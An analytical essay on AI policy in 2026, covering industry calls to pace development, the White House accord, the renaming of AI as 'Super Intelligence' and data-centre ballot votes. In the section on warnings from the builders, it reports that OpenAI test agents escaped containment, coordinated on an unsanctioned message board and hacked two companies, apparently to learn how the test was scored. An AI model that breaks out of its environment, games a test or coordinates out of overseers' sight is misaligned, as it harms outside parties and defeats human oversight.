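| 7 April | Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies published a petition on pacing |
| Early August | The White House and four companies reviewed a voluntary scheme for testing models before release |
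| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, accused the companies of gambling with people's lives |
| 12 September | Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Musk agreed |
| September | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a voluntary accord, and Trump told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" |
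| 3 November | Midterm elections, with 41 local votes on data centres |
| 30 November | Amodei proposed a law to limit how fast AI can improve AI |

### Warnings from the builders

In June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. It warned that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic asked only for the means to pause, which is easier to reconcile with Amodei's view in November that pausing was infeasible and undesirable. Some tension remains, because a working mechanism would make a pause feasible.

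OpenAI's incident came to light seven weeks later. The company had been testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision. The agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios described this as an attempt to get a higher score. METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated in August and found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

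Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident seems to have affected Altman. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In 2025 he had asked senators for regulation that would not slow his company down, but now he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as did Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

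The petition's main premise is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Executives had used the same premise for years to explain why they could not stop. The signatories, like campaigners for a pause, treat it as a reason for an agreement.

Critics accused the signatories of being naive about China, seeking rules that would suit their own companies, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself, according to a summary in The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. The last complaint has some force, because the signatories included senior people at rival companies who could have begun to coordinate. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like AI companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

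Coxon made a blunter complaint after three years of working on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He added that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic published its own call for a slowdown four days later.

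### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

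By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and giving outsiders enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
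3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He expected the third step to be the hardest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself.

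Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed and promised similar access for evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was already among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down, according to a comment by the Google researcher Stephanie Chan on the July petition. Agreeing about "pace" committed these men to little, since none of them had to say how fast was too fast, but the promise of access for evaluators was more concrete.

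Amodei distinguished his proposal from the 2023 call for a pause, which he said had "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

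This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter also called on companies to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit and helping governments set up regulators, neither of which required a more capable model. Three years later, the petition that Amodei signed said the world still lacked "the technical and governance tools" to slow down. He also wrote that pacing would give society more time for public debate, but a pause in 2023 would have done that too.

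### A race under a safety car

Amodei's plan keeps much of the framing of AI as a race. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". He had combined the same ideas before. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* presented AI as a strategic weapon of states, while Anthropic called for mandatory audits.

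Amodei is proposing that competitors in AI slow down together and keep their relative positions, much as racing drivers do behind a safety car until the track is clear after a crash. He compared the proposal to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

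This probably made the idea easier for company heads to accept than a pause, because none of them had to leave the race or admit that it should not have started. It may be harder for China to accept, because the missile treaties capped two arsenals of roughly equal size, but American officials and company heads want an agreement that keeps them ahead. China already seems to suspect that such an agreement is meant to keep it in second place.

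Others doubted that a company head should be setting the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei meant what he wrote, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argued that every proposal would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people who have similar skills and quite possibly earn several times as much. Karpf expects that such evaluators would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would be closer to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, whose false accounts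 it approved, than to bank supervision.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's essay asks governments to require the same access at every leading company, and in November he proposed a law. But Karpf could reply that a company that helps write the law will still base it on its own practices. The point about enforcement also became more pressing within two weeks, when the White House adopted the evaluators but not the enforcement.

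### The White House accord

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that he wanted America to keep its lead over China.

On 29 September he brought company leaders to the White House to sign an accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

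- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

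Both men could claim the accord as a success because it covers oversight but not speed. It includes an equivalent of Amodei's first step, the outside evaluator, but none of its four layers limits how quickly a company may build a more capable model. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models accessing systems they should not have. Amodei had treated such incidents as evidence that development was too fast. The accord counters that view by treating them as failures of internal control, which a company can fix without slowing down.

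### Renaming AI

The same day, Trump also signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the change covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents. The order left legal definitions alone for the time being, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, but Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

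The renaming reframed the technology by replacing "artificial," which suggests that someone made it, with "super," which suggests only that it is powerful or excellent. The title of the president's order, like Altman's sentence about the Intelligence Age, announces an era and so implies that it has already arrived.

The new name also creates a problem for people who want a prohibition. They had used "superintelligence" to mean a future system that nobody should build until it is safe, but under the order the word also covers the chatbot on a government website. A voter who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence could reasonably think the ban would take away tools people already use. If Congress adopted the broad definition, anyone drafting a ban would have to specify that they meant something else.

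The name could also work against the president. People who associate superintelligence with warnings of extinction may not be reassured when the government says it is here. Nobody seems to have tested how the public responds to the new term. There is also no good evidence that Trump chose it to confuse the campaign for a ban. He may just enjoy renaming things, as he had already renamed a gulf and a lake, both mentioned in Stanciuc's headline.

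### A bill in Congress

Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. It was the proposal most directly opposed to Trump's. The bill goes much further than Amodei would, since he wants training to continue. Krueger recalls that many people dismissed it as a messaging exercise.

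Sponsors sometimes introduce bills that can't pass so that supporters have something to demand. This bill gave Democrats a definite position. After the midterms Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top her party's agenda "on day one".

Members of Congress who wanted to respond to public concern also had milder options than a pause. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how, in early June, OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act.

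The industry spent heavily to influence who those legislators would be. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to help candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The spending shows that companies expected elections to matter and that they disagreed with one another. It is unlikely to have caused the turn towards slowing AI, since the larger fund opposed strict rules.

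### What the midterms were about

Krueger's figure for the November votes is correct. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) also reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 measures. Of those 40, voters approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and presumably rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain kinds of development, including data centres.

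All 41 measures were local, and more than two thirds were in two states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Towns also tend to hold such votes when a data centre is planned there or opponents have organised. So 40 out of 41 is a poor guide to how the country would vote. An October poll by Bowling Green State University is better evidence for Ohio, and it found 71 percent support there for a temporary ban on building new data centres.

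Krueger argues that these voters "want a pause on AI development itself", but none of the election reports gives that as the main reason. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, emphasises power bills and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. In Texas the complaint was often about money. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock (2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*) that rural voters had noticed the same people closing schools and "giving billions to data centers".

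The wording of some measures fits these explanations better than Krueger's. Four Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. That threshold fits concern about the grid or the size of the building better than opposition to AI, since a smaller centre can run the same chatbots. However, companies need the largest centres to train new models, and voters could only accept or reject the measures as worded.

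Krueger's stronger evidence comes from polls. He cites one in which 70 percent of Democrats supported American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. Other polls also show that about two thirds of Americans would at least accept a pause. Many of the people who voted against a data centre probably would too, but their votes add little to the polling evidence. To learn more from the votes, researchers would need to ask people in those towns for their reasons, or compare the results with votes on warehouses and other buildings that use a lot of land but are unrelated to AI.

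The contests for office are just as hard to interpret. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who demanded a moratorium on data centres, unseated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, where Republicans had held the office for 32 years. James Talarico won the state's Senate race after calling for an end to a tax exemption that could cost Texas $3.3 billion. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated a senator he had called "the face of data centers". But Democrats did well in much of the country, winning a majority of state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010. A president's party usually loses ground in midterms, so these candidates might have won on other issues.

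New Hampshire is a more useful case because its vulnerable Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, adopted the call for a moratorium and won. Her victory suggests that the issue is not only a Democratic one, although a single result doesn't show that the moratorium is why she won. But like Hinojosa, she was proposing to stop construction, which Krueger himself writes would not be enough to stop AI.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

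The Hugging Face incident can't have started the industry's change of position, because Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism 47 days before OpenAI revealed the incident. The Mythos disclosure in April and the growing use of AI to write AI companies' code both came before Anthropic's call. The petition's statement mentions automated research but not the hack. The timing fits much better for Altman, who was telling reporters about the need to pace AI eight days after OpenAI revealed the incident. So the incident probably strengthened a view some insiders already held and won over others who had resisted it.

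The companies also had commercial motives, as Karpf argues, but these don't all point the same way. A leader might welcome rules that preserve its lead. Its rivals might welcome rules that hold back the most advanced model while they catch up. Musk and Altman both had reasons to want Anthropic to go slower, so their agreement is weaker evidence of alarm than it first appears. Against that, Altman said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which is an expensive thing to do for show. (It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.)

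Endorsements from company heads made the case for slowing AI more respectable, but they don't explain the public's view or the ballot measures. A legislator could ignore a few hundred marchers more easily than the people who build the technology, and PauseAI gained tens of thousands of sign-ups in the month when those people spoke. The endorsements may have helped less with conservatives, since company heads' warnings didn't move them in the summer's dial tests. Majorities already thought AI was moving too fast in February, and the share had barely changed by late September. Local ballot measures usually have to qualify two or three months before an election, so organisers must have written most of these before Amodei's essay appeared.

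Concerns about bills, land and jobs best explain the votes on data centres, which happened whether or not residents knew about recursive self-improvement. Those concerns can't explain why more than a thousand well-paid engineers signed a petition.

The effect of the campaigns' messages is the hardest to measure. Campaigners had an interpretation ready when the incidents came, as critics of nuclear power did before Three Mile Island. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), a Future of Life Institute statement published on 5 May, called Mythos "a wakeup call" and concluded that big technology companies could not regulate themselves. Some of the demands of 2023, such as outside verification and a slowdown that includes every leading developer, reappeared in the industry's proposals. But Amodei says the earlier idea made little sense, and someone worried about rivals and accidents could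 reach the same demands without having read a campaigner's letter.

The case for slowing AI most likely gained ground because two separate changes coincided. People inside AI companies became alarmed by how quickly AI was improving and by what their own models had done. Meanwhile, members of the public who were already uneasy about AI began to oppose local data centers. Politicians such as Ansari and campaigners such as Krueger are now trying to combine these concerns into a single demand, but the November results don't show whether they have succeeded.

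### Policy by December

Most of the changes in national policy are voluntary. Under the scheme the White House reviewed in August, companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The accord added the four layers of control. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

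Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the company is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about this. He had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. After seeing the figure of 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have put the slower speed at 85. If six more generations of models stand between today's AI and the critical level, as he supposes, the waits would total at most 84 days. His metaphor leaves out the other developers, who are Amodei's reason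 for not stopping. Still, in September Amodei wanted to gain a year or two, and Lifland's group estimates that even the 60 to 90 days he wants in law would gain only about two months.

The only new binding limits from the November votes are local limits on buildings. No federal law slows the development of AI, sets a speed limit on self-improvement or requires companies to let evaluators in. The United States and China have not agreed to limit what either builds. Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, but subpoenas can only compel testimony and documents, and cannot pause development. The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump can veto it until January 2029, and overriding him would take a two-thirds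 vote in both houses.
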